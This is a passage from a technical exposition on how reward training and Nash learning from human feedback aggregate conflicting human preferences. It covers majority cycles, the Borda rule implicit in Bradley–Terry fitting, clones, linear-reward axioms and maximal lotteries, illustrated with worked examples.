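Liu and colleagues make this last point precise by saying that a reward score captures a population's preferences if r(y) > r(y′) whenever a majority prefers y to y′. This condition is much weaker than Bradley–Terry because the size of the gap between scores is irrelevant. Even so, no score can satisfy it for the necklace prompt, since that would require r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). If there are no ties and no cycles, the majority preferences form a ranking, and any scores that decrease down that ranking satisfy the condition. A suitable score therefore exists exactly when there is no cycle.

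How often that happens depends on where the rankings come from. Liu and colleagues consider m people who each draw a ranking of n responses independently at random, under two models:

- Under impartial culture, all n! rankings are equally likely.
- Under the Luce model, each response has a positive weight. A person fills the ranking from the top, and at each place draws one of the remaining responses with probability proportional to its weight.

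With at least three people and three responses, the probability of a cycle under both models is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where n is the number of responses and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. It therefore approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. For the Luce model, the weights must stay between two fixed positive bounds, and the constants depend on those bounds and on the number of people. The probability of a Condorcet winner also falls to zero, but more slowly. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it shrinks like 1/√n for three people and at a rate close to 1/n for a large odd number of people.

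Liu and colleagues concede that impartial culture can be unrealistic, and they offer the Luce model as a more flexible alternative. But the Luce model changes what the result means, because it produces no majority cycles in a very large population when the weights are unequal. The probability that a random person ranks y above y′ is the weight of y divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley–Terry formula with the logarithm of the weight as the score. Majorities in such a population therefore always favor the response with the higher weight, and one reward score represents the pairwise preferences perfectly.

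The cycles in the theorem come from keeping the number of people fixed while the number of responses grows. A few people who rank thousands of responses of similar quality will produce a cycle somewhere by chance. This is a problem for a developer who relies on a small panel, but asking more people would solve it. The necklace cycle, by contrast, comes from three groups who want different things, so it would remain however many people took part.

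The bounds on the weights also guarantee that even the worst response has a fixed minimum chance of beating the best one. That may be reasonable for a set of competent answers, but not for the set of all possible texts, most of which are gibberish.

### How often cycles occur in real rankings

Political elections almost always have a Condorcet winner. Todd and Volić found one in 536 of 538 ranked elections in the United States, 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections, and all 328 Australian elections. One exception was a three-candidate school board race in Oakland in 2022, which had the same structure as the necklace prompt. Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46.

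Condorcet winners are less common in smaller and more varied polls. Of 22,309 polls from a free online voting service, only 73.62% had one. The polls with a Condorcet winner averaged 33 ballots and 9 options, which is closer to the scale of a labeling project than a city election is. Some of the other polls may have had exact ties instead of cycles, since ties are common when few people vote. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, 86% of the elections have a Condorcet winner, but the share ranges from about 96% for the datasets with the most similar rankings to 37% for the rankings of cities.

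The evidence closest to language model training comes from images. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked professional designers to compare graphic designs from four AI models in *TASTE*. Five designers judged the designs for each prompt on one of nine criteria, such as typography or color harmony, with 80 prompts per criterion. The researchers counted how often the majority preferences contained a cycle, and drew samples of the same size from three older datasets for comparison.

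| Rankings of four options by five people | Prompts or samples with a cycle |
|---|---|
| Uniformly random rankings | 21.1% |
| Films (MovieLens) | 14.6% |
| Sushi | 10.7% |
| Photo-style AI images (HPSv2) | 6.0% |
| AI graphic designs (TASTE), by criterion | 6.2% to 15.0% |

Real people thus produce fewer cycles than random rankings do, although the rate was not clearly lower on five of the nine design criteria. Some of these cycles must be due to the small panels, because five people can produce a cycle by chance even when the population they come from has none.

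Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers share a weak common order, and that the low cycle rates rule out factions with incompatible tastes. The second conclusion goes too far, because two camps with exactly opposite rankings would produce no cycles. In any panel of five, one camp would have at least three members, and the majority preferences would match that camp's ranking. Cycles require at least three different rankings that conflict in a particular way, so a low rate of cycles is poor evidence that people agree.

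None of these datasets contains rankings of text. Someone could do the same count for language model responses using CoVal, but would first have to break its many ties.

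## The Borda rule inside reward training

The Borda rule picks B for the necklace prompt, and under ideal conditions reward training does the same. The rule gives a response one point each time a person ranks it above another response, and the response with the most points wins. Dividing a response's points by the number of people gives the sum of its pairwise shares. A's total is 0.65 (against B) + 0.40 (against C) = 1.05, B's is 0.35 + 0.75 = 1.10, and C's is 0.60 + 0.25 = 0.85. B wins, although 65% of people prefer A to B.

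Dividing each total by the number of rivals, here two, gives the response's average share of wins, which is its Borda score. Sorting by average position gives the same order, because a response drops one place for every response that a person ranks above it. The average positions are 1.90 for B, 1.95 for A and 2.15 for C. OpenAI's CoVal team also averaged positions to rank responses for the whole crowd.

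### From Bradley–Terry scores to Borda scores

A developer who fits Bradley–Terry scores gets the Borda order without ever choosing it. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation behind this result to Zermelo, and several people rediscovered it before Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell restated it for RLHF in 2023. The proof is short, but it assumes ideal conditions:

- There is one prompt with a finite list of responses.
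- The developer knows the share P(y ≻ z) for every pair, and every pair counts equally.
- The reward model can give each response any score, independently of the others.
- Some set of finite scores minimizes the training loss.

Let σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), so that σ(r(y) − r(z)) is the Bradley–Terry probability that a random person prefers y to z. Training minimizes

L(r) = −Σ P(y ≻ z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)), summed over all ordered pairs of different responses.

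Now vary the score of one response y and hold the others fixed. The derivative of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), and P(z ≻ y) = 1 − P(y ≻ z), so the terms that contain r(y) simplify to

∂L/∂r(y) = Σ [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)], summed over all z other than y.

At the minimum this derivative is zero, which means that

Σ P(y ≻ z) = Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The left side is y's Borda total, and the right side is the total that the fitted scores predict. Training therefore matches every response's total, even if it gets individual pairs wrong.

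Adding ½ to both sides turns the right side into f(r(y)), where f(t) = Σ σ(t − r(z)). The sum now includes y itself, whose term is σ(0) = ½. Because f is strictly increasing and the same for every response, one response has a higher Borda total than another exactly when it has a higher reward score.

For the necklace prompt, the fitted scores are about 0.13 for B, 0.07 for A and −0.20 for C. They predict that 48% of people prefer A to B (the true share is 65%), 58% prefer B to C (75%) and 57% prefer A to C (40%). Each prediction is off by about 17 percentage points, but the errors cancel when each response's shares against the other two are added.

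B leads A by only 0.067, but the next stage of training can magnify that gap. It roughly doubles the odds of B relative to A when β = 0.1 and multiplies them by about 800 when β = 0.01.

If some responses appear in the comparisons more often than others, wins against them count for more. For example, if the sampling produces B twice as often as A or C, A comes first because its 65% win over B carries extra weight. Developers often add a penalty on large scores, which guarantees a finite minimum. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) extend the equation above to show that this penalty does not change the order. DPO can depart from the Borda order for reasons related to its dependence on the starting model.

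### Is a compromise response a good choice?

A response can win under Borda without being many people's favorite, as long as few people rank it low. B is the last choice of 25% of the necklace population, compared with 35% for A and 40% for C. Halpern and colleagues describe the rule as favoring broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones.

That is a reasonable aim for a single model that has to serve everyone, particularly when majorities are narrow. Borda also gives majorities some weight. A Condorcet winner gets more than half the votes in each contest, so its average share is above one half. The average over all responses is exactly one half, so a Condorcet winner can never come last. By the same argument, a response that loses every contest can never come first.

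But Borda can fail to choose the option that a majority ranks first. In an example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, two people rank three colors red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins although three of the five people put blue first.

Red wins only because green is on the list, even though everyone prefers red to green. Without green, blue beats red by three votes to two. I think this is a more serious objection than the majority's disappointment, because a compromise between people is much harder for a developer to defend when it depends on including an option nobody would choose.

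Critics also complain that rewarding broad acceptability favors bland answers over distinctive ones. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) connects this to models that feel like "the safe average" and suggests that the training loss may contribute, along with explicit safety training. This is plausible, but blandness alone is weak evidence for it. A direct test would be to train models on the same comparisons with different aggregation rules and compare how bland their answers are.

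Whether a compromise is better also depends on how much people dislike their second choice. A ranking does not record that, so Borda can choose a response that leaves people less satisfied on average than another would. This loss is measured in a later section.

### Training on majority labels

According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers keep only the majority's choice on each pair. The proof above shows why training then follows Copeland's rule: every pairwise share becomes 1 or 0, so a response's total is the number of majority contests it wins. In the color example, blue wins two contests, red one and green none, so blue now comes first.

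Training on majority labels puts a Condorcet winner first. Xiao and colleagues prove that when people have complete rankings, the scores also reproduce the whole majority ranking if the majority preferences form one, and that unanimity, which Borda already satisfies, still holds. With a single label per pair, unanimity can fail, because if those labels form a cycle, A and B get equal scores even when the only label comparing them favors A.

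Xiao and colleagues call the good behavior of single-label training "largely incidental" because it results from developers saving money on labels. If a developer pays for several labels per pair and trains on each one separately, the training moves back toward the Borda rule.

Majority labels also cause a technical problem. A label of 1 trains the model to predict that everyone prefers the winner, which would require an infinite gap in scores. If there is a Condorcet winner, the loss keeps falling as its score rises, so training needs a penalty on large scores or some other way to limit them.

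### Paraphrases change the winner

Suppose a developer adds a paraphrase of A, called A′, to the responses for the necklace prompt, and everyone ranks it immediately below A. The Borda totals change a great deal, even though nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C.

| Response | Original total | Everyone prefers A to A′ | Half prefer A, half prefer A′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.05 | 2.05 | 1.55 |
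| A′ | – | 1.05 | 1.55 |
| B | 1.10 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| C | 0.85 | 1.45 | 1.45 |

A now wins. It gains a full point because everyone ranks it above its paraphrase, while B gains only 0.35. The last column shows that A and its paraphrase would both finish ahead of B even if people were evenly split between the two.

Voting theorists call such near-duplicates clones. They are a particular problem for language models, because a model's answers to a prompt tend to repeat a few ideas in slightly different words. The number of versions of each idea depends on how the developer sampled the answers. Majority labels do not solve the problem. Under Copeland's rule, all three original responses tie, but adding A′ puts A and C ahead with two wins each.

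Procaccia and colleagues call a method robust to approximate clones if, when a response close enough to an existing one is added, the two receive nearly the same score and no existing score changes by more than a small amount. They prove that the usual Bradley–Terry fit with a penalty on large scores does not meet this standard.

One remedy is to give less weight to responses in crowded regions of the space of possible responses. Each response is a point in this space, and its weight is the share of the space closer to it than to any other response in the data. A comparison between two responses then counts in proportion to the product of their weights. The fitted scores rank responses by weighted win rate, in which a win over a response counts in proportion to that response's weight.

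For the necklace prompt, suppose B and C each have a weight of one third, and A and A′ share the remaining third equally. If people are evenly split between A and A′, and a comparison of a response with itself counts as a tie, the weighted win rates are 0.533 for B, 0.517 for both A and A′, and 0.450 for C. These win rates for A, B and C are the same as before the paraphrase was added, so B wins again.

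If everyone prefers A to A′, however, A's weighted win rate rises to 0.600 and A still beats B. The theorem does not cover this case. It assumes that each person's scores change gradually between similar responses and that their choices are noisy, so people would be almost evenly divided between near-duplicates. Complete rankings without noise can violate this near-even split, since everyone might notice the same spelling mistake and rank that version lower.

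The remedy also needs a good measure of similarity. In practice, the developer has to choose an embedding, which represents a text's features as a list of numbers, and decide how large the space of possible responses is. If the embedding places a correct answer very close to a subtly wrong one, the method treats them as near-duplicates. Halpern and colleagues observe that the developer no longer has to find duplicates but must specify when two responses count as close.

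Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, descriptions about romance had the highest average score on the original data, but descriptions about art scored highest after the researchers added clones. The weighted fit gave nearly the same averages on both datasets.

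The demonstration uses one prompt and simulated people, and the researchers do not claim to know how common the problem is in practice. Their theory also assumes many comparisons of every pair, but each description in the experiment appeared in only one comparison. They suggest grouping similar responses to address this, which makes the measure of similarity even more important.

### When a reward model scores responses by their features

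The Borda proof assumes that every response can have its own score. A real reward model uses the same parameters for all responses, so it can score texts that nobody has compared, but changing one score also changes others. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study the simplest version of this restriction, which they call linear social choice.

In this model, each response c has a fixed list of features x_c, and its reward is a weighted sum of them, r(c) = θ₁x_c1 + … + θ_d x_cd. Training adjusts only the weights θ, much like training a final layer on top of a frozen pretrained language model to make a reward model. Each person also ranks responses by a weighted sum of the same features, with their own weights, so the reward model could reproduce any one person's ranking exactly.

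Ge and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training can violate two requirements. The first is unanimity, now applied to rewards. The second is pairwise majority consistency, which means that if the majority preferences form a ranking and some choice of weights can produce it, training must return that ranking. Training with a broad class of convex losses can also violate both, so switching to another standard loss does not solve the problem.

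Their counterexample uses three responses and a slightly shifted copy of each. The table below gives a numerical instance in which 60% of people have the weights (1, 3) and 40% have (−1, 0).

| Response | Features | Score for the 60% | Score for the 40% | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | (2, 1) | 5.00 | −2.00 | 0.53 |
| D′ | (1.9, 1) | 4.90 | −1.90 | 0.51 |
| E | (1, 1) | 4.00 | −1.00 | 0.31 |
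| E′ | (0.9, 1) | 3.90 | −0.90 | 0.29 |
| F′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| F | (0, 0) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Everyone prefers F′ to F, but the fitted reward puts F ahead. This also violates pairwise majority consistency, because the 60% group's ranking agrees with every majority and the weights (1, 3) would produce it. (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, point out that the published proof contains an incorrect value of θ, which is fixable. The weights in the table do produce the required rankings.)

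The failure comes from the other 14 pairs, on which the two groups disagree. The best fit to those pairs has weights of about (0.22, 0.09), which give a higher reward to responses with a larger first feature. F′ has a slightly smaller first feature than F, so it gets a lower reward. F′ would come out ahead only if the second weight were more than twice the first, which would make the predictions for the other pairs worse. Since F and F′ have nearly the same features, getting their order wrong adds very little to the loss.

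The damage in this example is also small. The two rewards differ by about 0.02, so with β = 0.1 later training multiplies the odds of F over F′ by about 1.2. The theorem proves that a unanimous preference can be reversed, but not that this happens often or by a large amount.

#### A rule that respects unanimity

Ge and colleagues show that training a linear reward on majority labels gives pairwise majority consistency, but that no linear rule based only on majority winners can guarantee unanimity. The features sometimes rule out the majority ranking, so any possible output must reverse at least one majority preference. A rule based only on majority winners treats a preference held by 51% of people the same as one held by everyone, so for some population it reverses a unanimous preference.

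This does not contradict Xiao and colleagues, who let every response have its own score. An and colleagues list Bradley–Terry training in a table as satisfying unanimity, which is correct for such unrestricted scores but not for linear ones.

Ge and colleagues propose a repair called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, where Pareto optimality is another name for unanimity. It builds a ranking from the top:

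1. Consider only rankings that some choice of weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference.
2. Among the responses that can come first in such a ranking, put the one that wins the most majority contests first.
3. Keep that choice fixed and fill each remaining place in the same way.

For the six responses above, this rule returns the 60% group's ranking, with F′ ahead of F. The rule satisfies unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. If a majority of people rank the same response first, the rule also ranks it first. Moving the winner up in someone's ranking never makes it lose.

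The number of small linear programs to solve grows with the square of the number of responses. A linear program is a standard type of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently, so this is manageable for a short list. But the method replaces ordinary loss-based training and requires knowing which preferences are unanimous. It also assumes that features can explain every person's ranking. If no choice of weights is consistent with all the unanimous preferences, the rule returns nothing.

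### Larger reward models and better data

Using a more flexible reward model does not remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that Bradley–Terry training can still violate unanimity and pairwise majority consistency when people's preferences are linear but the reward can be a polynomial of any fixed degree. Unanimity can also fail for small neural networks with one hidden layer, a fixed width and suitable limits on their parameters.

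Their examples need more responses as the model becomes more flexible. The example for a polynomial of degree 2 requires 8 responses, and the one for degree 10 requires 112. This fits the Borda result, since a model that can give every response in the data its own score satisfies unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the failure extends to deeper networks and to transformers of a fixed size, but have not proved it.

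They also ask whether better comparison data could restore unanimity. The difference between two responses' features gives each comparison a direction and a length in feature space. Common directions and long differences have more influence on the loss, which is why training could sacrifice F′ in the example above. If comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal length, and at least two people have different weights, a linear reward satisfies unanimity in every direction, including ones that a finite dataset would miss.

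It is easy to make the lengths equal by rescaling the differences before computing the loss. Even coverage is much harder to achieve, because embeddings have hundreds of dimensions and real responses occupy only part of the space. Both conditions matter. Hollender and Kraiczy give an example in which the directions are evenly spread but the lengths are unequal, and unanimity fails.

Pairwise majority consistency can fail even with this ideal data, though it may not be desirable. If two groups want opposite things, the requirement makes the reward switch completely from the first group's weights to the second's as the second group grows from 49% to 51%. A developer may well prefer a gradual change.

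When hundreds of people rank the responses, they will rarely all agree, so unanimity has limited relevance. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore apply their results mainly to training in which the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A response that is better on all three should get a higher reward.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) separates the error in reward learning into two kinds. The first occurs when the features cannot distinguish responses that people judge differently. The second occurs when the features distinguish the responses but no single set of scores can produce all the pairwise shares, as in a majority cycle. More detailed features reduce the first kind of error but can expose more of the second. In experiments on jokes, sushi and language model answers, the total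 error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

If a detailed set of features contains all the information in a coarse one, a sufficiently flexible reward need not depend on the extra detail, so the best possible fit cannot get worse. A minimum at an intermediate size must therefore come from limits on the reward, the data or the training, and does not show that coarse features aggregate preferences better. Coarse features hide a cycle by treating different responses as the same, but people still disagree about those responses.

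### How much linear rewards have to bend

Nasipuri and colleagues measure how far a linear reward is from meeting the requirements on a given set of rankings. Suppose three responses have a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can rank them only in increasing or decreasing order of that feature, so it cannot produce the other four possible rankings. Adding a separate correction to each response's reward makes every ranking possible. Nasipuri and colleagues call the total size of these corrections slack, and use it to measure how far the features fall short.

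The method finds the smallest total slack that puts the preferred response ahead by a chosen margin η in every unanimous or majority comparison. If the majority preferences contain cycles, it first drops enough of them to break the cycles, without dropping any unanimous preference. It then finds the minimum slack with a single linear program, which always has a solution.

For m responses, the smallest total slack is at most η⌊m²/4⌋. Some sets of rankings need at least half that amount, so the worst case grows with the square of m.

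A developer cannot use these corrections for new responses because none have been computed for them. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a second version that also penalizes the linear part of the reward when it alone falls short of the margin. They tested both versions on a dataset in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. Each trial combined 500 groups, or 2,000 statements, and used 768 features per statement. The table shows how often the linear part alone reversed a preference.

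| Method | All preferences | Unanimous | Other majorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Smallest slack | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Slack plus penalty | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The first row is evidence that unanimity fails in practice, although the failure affects only about one unanimous preference in 45. Reversed majorities are ten times as common. Some of these reversals are expected, because Bradley–Terry training fits the size of each majority as well as its direction.

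With a margin of 0.00001, the total slack was about 0.002 for both new methods. Separating the four statements in all 500 groups without any features would take a total slack of at most 0.02, so the features removed roughly nine tenths of it. But the researchers counted reversals among the same preferences they had used to choose the weights, and 768 weights give a model a lot of freedom to fit 500 short rankings. A fair comparison with Bradley–Terry training would need to count reversals in groups whose rankings were not used to train either method.

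## Maximal lotteries: a win rate of one half against any rival

If a rule picks a single response for the necklace prompt, a majority will prefer a different one. A model can avoid this by varying its answer, because some mixture of the three responses has an average win rate of at least one half against any rival.

### The game and its solution

Suppose two players each choose a response to the same prompt without seeing the other's choice. If the first chooses y and the second chooses y′, the second pays the first the majority margin m(y, y′). One player's gain is the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum. It is also symmetric, because m(y′, y) = −m(y, y′). Players may choose at random, and if they use the lotteries p and q, the first player's average payoff is the expected margin

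M(p, q) = Σ p(y) q(y′) m(y, y′), summed over all pairs y, y′.

A maximal lottery is a lottery p with M(p, q) ≥ 0 for every lottery q. We only need to check rivals q that always give one response, because the margin against a mixture is an average of the margins against the responses in it.

The proof that such a lottery always exists uses John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. In any zero-sum game with finitely many choices, there is a value v such that the first player has a lottery that earns at least v on average whatever the second does, and the second has a lottery that keeps the first player's average to at most v. The rest follows from symmetry:

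1. Every lottery has an expected margin of zero against itself, because m(y, y′) and m(y′, y) cancel.
2. Whatever lottery the first player uses, the second could use the same one and hold the payoff to zero, so v is not positive.
3. Whatever lottery the second player uses, the first could use the same one and earn zero, so v is not negative.
4. Therefore v = 0, and a lottery that guarantees the first player v is maximal.

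The expected margin is the chance that a random person prefers the lottery's response, minus the chance that they prefer the rival's. If it is at least zero, the win rate is at least one half when ties count as half a win, and higher if they count as a full win. This gives what Cai and Zheng call (1, ½)-robust alignment, which means that a model that gives one response has a win rate of at least one half against every rival on every prompt.

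No model that gives one response can guarantee a fixed win rate above one half on every prompt. Suppose there are n responses and all n! rankings are equally common, so people split evenly on every pair. A lottery's win rate against response y is then ½ + p(y)/2. Some response has probability at most 1/n, so the win rate against it is at most ½ + 1/(2n), which approaches one half as n grows.

According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015), Kreweras published the idea of maximal lotteries in 1965, and Fishburn proposed it independently in 1984 and studied it in more detail. Kreweras used only the winner of each majority contest, not the size of the margin. Economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists later rediscovered maximal lotteries or close variants, and machine learning researchers also call a maximal lottery a "von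 Neumann winner".

### The lottery for the necklace prompt

A maximal lottery p ties exactly with every response it sometimes gives. M(p, p) is zero, and it is an average of p's margins against those responses. None of those margins is negative, so they must all be zero. All three necklace responses need some probability, because each one alone loses to one of the others, and a mixture of only two loses to the better of the two.

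If the lottery gives A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c, there are three equations:

- Against A: −0.30b + 0.20c = 0
- Against B: 0.30a − 0.50c = 0
- Against C: −0.20a + 0.50b = 0

They give c = 1.5b and a = 2.5b. The probabilities must add up to one, so the lottery gives A 50%, B 20% and C 30% of the time. Multiplying these probabilities by the margins confirms that each response ties with it:

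| Rival | From A | From B | From C | Expected margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | −0.06 | +0.06 | 0 |
| Always B | +0.15 | 0 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Always C | −0.10 | +0.10 | 0 | 0 |

Under Cai and Zheng's convention for ties, the win rates are 75% against A, 60% against B and 65% against C.

In a cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. A gets 50% because B beats C by 0.50, which is half the total of the three margins. A's own margins affect its probability only through that total. If more people ranked A above B, C would become more likely and A less likely, a failure of monotonicity that a later section covers. Kreweras's version counts every win equally, whatever its margin, and gives each response one third.

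A linear program efficiently finds a maximal lottery over a finite list of responses. The maximal lottery is unique if an odd number of people submit strict rankings, as Brandl and Brandt (2026) note in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*. If an even number of people split equally between two responses, every lottery over the two is maximal.

### When one response gets all the probability

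If there is a Condorcet winner w, the maximal lottery always selects w. Any other lottery sometimes selects a response that loses to w and never selects one that beats it, so its expected margin against w is negative. If there is no Condorcet winner and no pair is tied, every response loses to some other, so the maximal lottery must randomize over two or more responses.

One text is unlikely to beat every other possible text, so Maura-Rivero and colleagues use the Smith set, the smallest nonempty set of responses that each beat everything outside it. For a request to summarize the French Revolution, it might contain many good summaries that beat all the poor ones but not one another. Without ties, a maximal lottery selects only responses from this set. It also never selects a response if there is another that everyone prefers to it.

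### Nash learning as a voting rule

The goal of NLHF, the game between two policies introduced earlier, is the maximal lottery if there is no penalty for leaving the starting model. Munos and colleagues use the share P(y ≻ y′) as the payoff instead of the margin, 2P − 1, but this rescaling does not change the best lotteries. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the equivalence holds when people may be indifferent, if indifference counts as half a preference each way. When the data show only which response people selected, it still holds if indifferent people choose at random. It can fail if they tend to click the first response, so developers should randomize the order.

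The game covers too many possible texts to write out in full, so training relies on samples. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO). The model writes several responses, and each earns a reward equal to the average share of people who prefer it to the others in the batch. This reward resembles a Borda score, except that the rival responses come from the current model. Once the model stops giving a bad response, beating it no longer adds to the reward. The final policy is a mixture of the versions from every round.

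Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, instead has the current model compete against a blend of itself and the starting model. They prove that the latest version converges to the equilibrium of the game with a penalty, so the algorithm doesn't need to store older versions. The proof treats the model as a table of separate probabilities, so it does not directly apply to neural networks.

They also argue that a preference model depends much less than a reward model on which responses appear in the data, because the share of people who prefer A to B doesn't change with how often the two are compared. With little data, though, the model's estimate of that share can still be poor.

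#### What the penalty changes

Both players usually pay the KL penalty for departing from the starting model ρ, which *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) justifies on the same grounds as in RLHF. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, writes the equilibrium as

π(y) proportional to ρ(y) × exp(W(y)/β),

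where W(y) is the chance that a random person prefers y to a response drawn from π, with ties counting half. RLHF's best lottery has the same form but with a fixed reward score in place of W(y). Since W(y) lies between 0 and 1, the penalized game can multiply the odds of one response over another by at most exp(1/β).

This equilibrium is generally not a maximal lottery. The table shows the equilibrium for the necklace prompt when the starting model gives the three responses equally often. Ties count as half a win in the last column.

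| Penalty weight β | A | B | C | Lowest win rate against one response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33% | 33% | 33% | 46.7% |
| 0.1 | 44% | 32% | 24% | 47.5% |
| 0.01 | 51% | 21% | 28% | 49.7% |
| No penalty | 50% | 20% | 30% | 50.0% |

The definition of the equilibrium bounds the loss in win rate. At equilibrium the penalized payoff is one half, and a rival cannot lower it by switching to always giving y. The rival's penalty for that switch is β log(1/ρ(y)), so the trained model's win rate against y is at least ½ − β log(1/ρ(y)). With β = 0.01, this bound is about 45% if the starting model gave y one time in a hundred. If the starting model would have produced that exact text with probability 10⁻⁵⁰, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. A win rate of at least one half against every possible response is therefore guaranteed only in the unpenalized game, and even there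 it holds for real people only if the preference model predicts their choices correctly.

### The color experiments

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the theory in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* by asking a small language model for its favorite color. They made three copies of Gemma 2 2B, a pretrained model without instruction tuning. One became the reward model for RLHF, another the RLHF policy, and the third a policy trained with SPO. Each dataset contained 2,048 simulated comparisons. For each comparison, they drew two colors and one person at random and recorded which color that person ranked higher.

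| Simulated population | RLHF gives | SPO gives |
|---|---|---|
| Two rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | Red, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| The same people without green | Blue, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| One each: red, green, blue; green, blue, red; blue, red, green | Green, always | Each color about 33% of the time |

In the first two rows, RLHF gives the Borda winners from the color example in the previous section. In the third row, it gives green only because of chance in training.

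The experiment is a good check of the theory but a weak comparison of practical methods. SPO used the shares of people directly from the dataset, while RLHF had to learn a reward model. SPO also trained for 30 epochs and RLHF for 4, and a tenth of each SPO batch consisted of colors drawn uniformly so that all three kept appearing. Neither method used a KL penalty. The experiment had only one prompt and three one-word answers, so it also avoided the difficulty of estimating preferences over long texts.

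There is some evidence from longer text. Munos and colleagues trained models to summarize documents, and Nash-MD did better than their RLHF baseline. The judge was another language model, PaLM 2, so the result is little evidence about people who disagree with one another.

#### Irrelevant alternatives

Maximal lottery methods do not satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives in general, although Maura-Rivero and colleagues conclude from the first two populations that they do. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) gives a counterexample in which two of three voters prefer one option to another, so the less popular option has probability zero. Adding a third option creates a cycle and raises that probability to one third. With the necklaces, B's probability likewise rises from zero against A alone to 20% once C is on the list.

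Brandl and colleagues point out that a maximal lottery does remain maximal if we remove responses to which it gives probability zero. Green has probability zero in the first population, which is why its presence made no difference. C has positive probability in the necklace lottery, so removing it changes the result.

### The axiomatic case

The main theoretical argument for maximal lotteries is a theorem by Brandl, Brandt and Seedig about two kinds of consistency.

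Population consistency means that if two separate groups each choose the same lottery, the combined group chooses it too. A developer who collects rankings in two countries and gets the same lottery from both would not want a different one after pooling the data. Maximal lotteries satisfy this because the pooled margins are weighted averages of the two groups' margins, so a lottery with no negative expected margin against any rival in either group has none in the combined group.

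Composition consistency concerns clones, which are responses that sit next to each other in everyone's ranking. Adding clones of a response must not change any other response's probability, and the response and its clones must split its original probability in the same proportions as if they were the only options. In the previous section, adding a paraphrase A′ just below A in every ranking changed the Borda winner from B to A. With A′ added, the maximal lottery still gives A 50%, B 20% and C 30%, leaving A′ with 0%.

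No rule that only selects a set of winners can satisfy both conditions. Among rules that return lotteries, only the rule that returns all maximal lotteries satisfies both. The theorem also assumes that small changes in the population do not cause arbitrary jumps in the result, and that the rule usually returns a single lottery.

Each of the two conditions rules out a plausible alternative. One is to cube the margins in the necklace game, which would give A 78%, B 5% and C 17%. This variant satisfies composition consistency but not, in general, population consistency. Another is random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and returns their favorite response. It satisfies population consistency but not composition consistency. Suppose 60% of all people prefer A to its clone A′, but most of those who rank the pair at the top prefer A′. Random dictatorship then returns A′ more often than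 A, although it would favor A if they were the only two options.

Brandl and Brandt extend the theorem from shares of a population to finite numbers of voters. They also give a version that needs only the first half of composition consistency, that clones leave other responses' probabilities unchanged. This version also requires that a response that never loses a majority vote be among the possible results. Both versions assume an unlimited supply of possible responses. With a finite supply, other rules can satisfy the two main conditions, though every lottery they choose is still approximately maximal.

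Maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies the axioms in these results, but a developer need not accept all the axioms. With just two responses, the axioms already require the majority's choice to get all the probability. A developer who prefers random dictatorship, which satisfies population consistency and the weaker clone condition, can keep both. They would have to reject either the rule for sharing probability among clones or the special treatment of majority winners, and rejecting either one isn't obviously unreasonable.

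### Answers decided by chance

One objection to the lottery is that the answer a person gets may depend on luck. For the necklace prompt, the 35% who rank A last get it half the time. They get their favorite, B, only 20% of the time, while the smaller 25% group gets its favorite 30% of the time. The lottery does not lose to any response on average, but it does not necessarily treat groups in proportion to their size.

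Brandl and colleagues accept that a lottery would be highly controversial for electing a president. They think it suits small decisions that recur, such as where coworkers have lunch or which song a station plays next, because luck evens out over time. A chatbot's answers are closer to these cases, although someone who asks an important question only once can't count on luck evening out. They also argue that maximal lotteries choose randomly only when majority opinion has no clear winner, and then usually among few options. In simulations with up to 30 options, fewer than four on average had a positive probability of being chosen.

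### A bare majority takes everything

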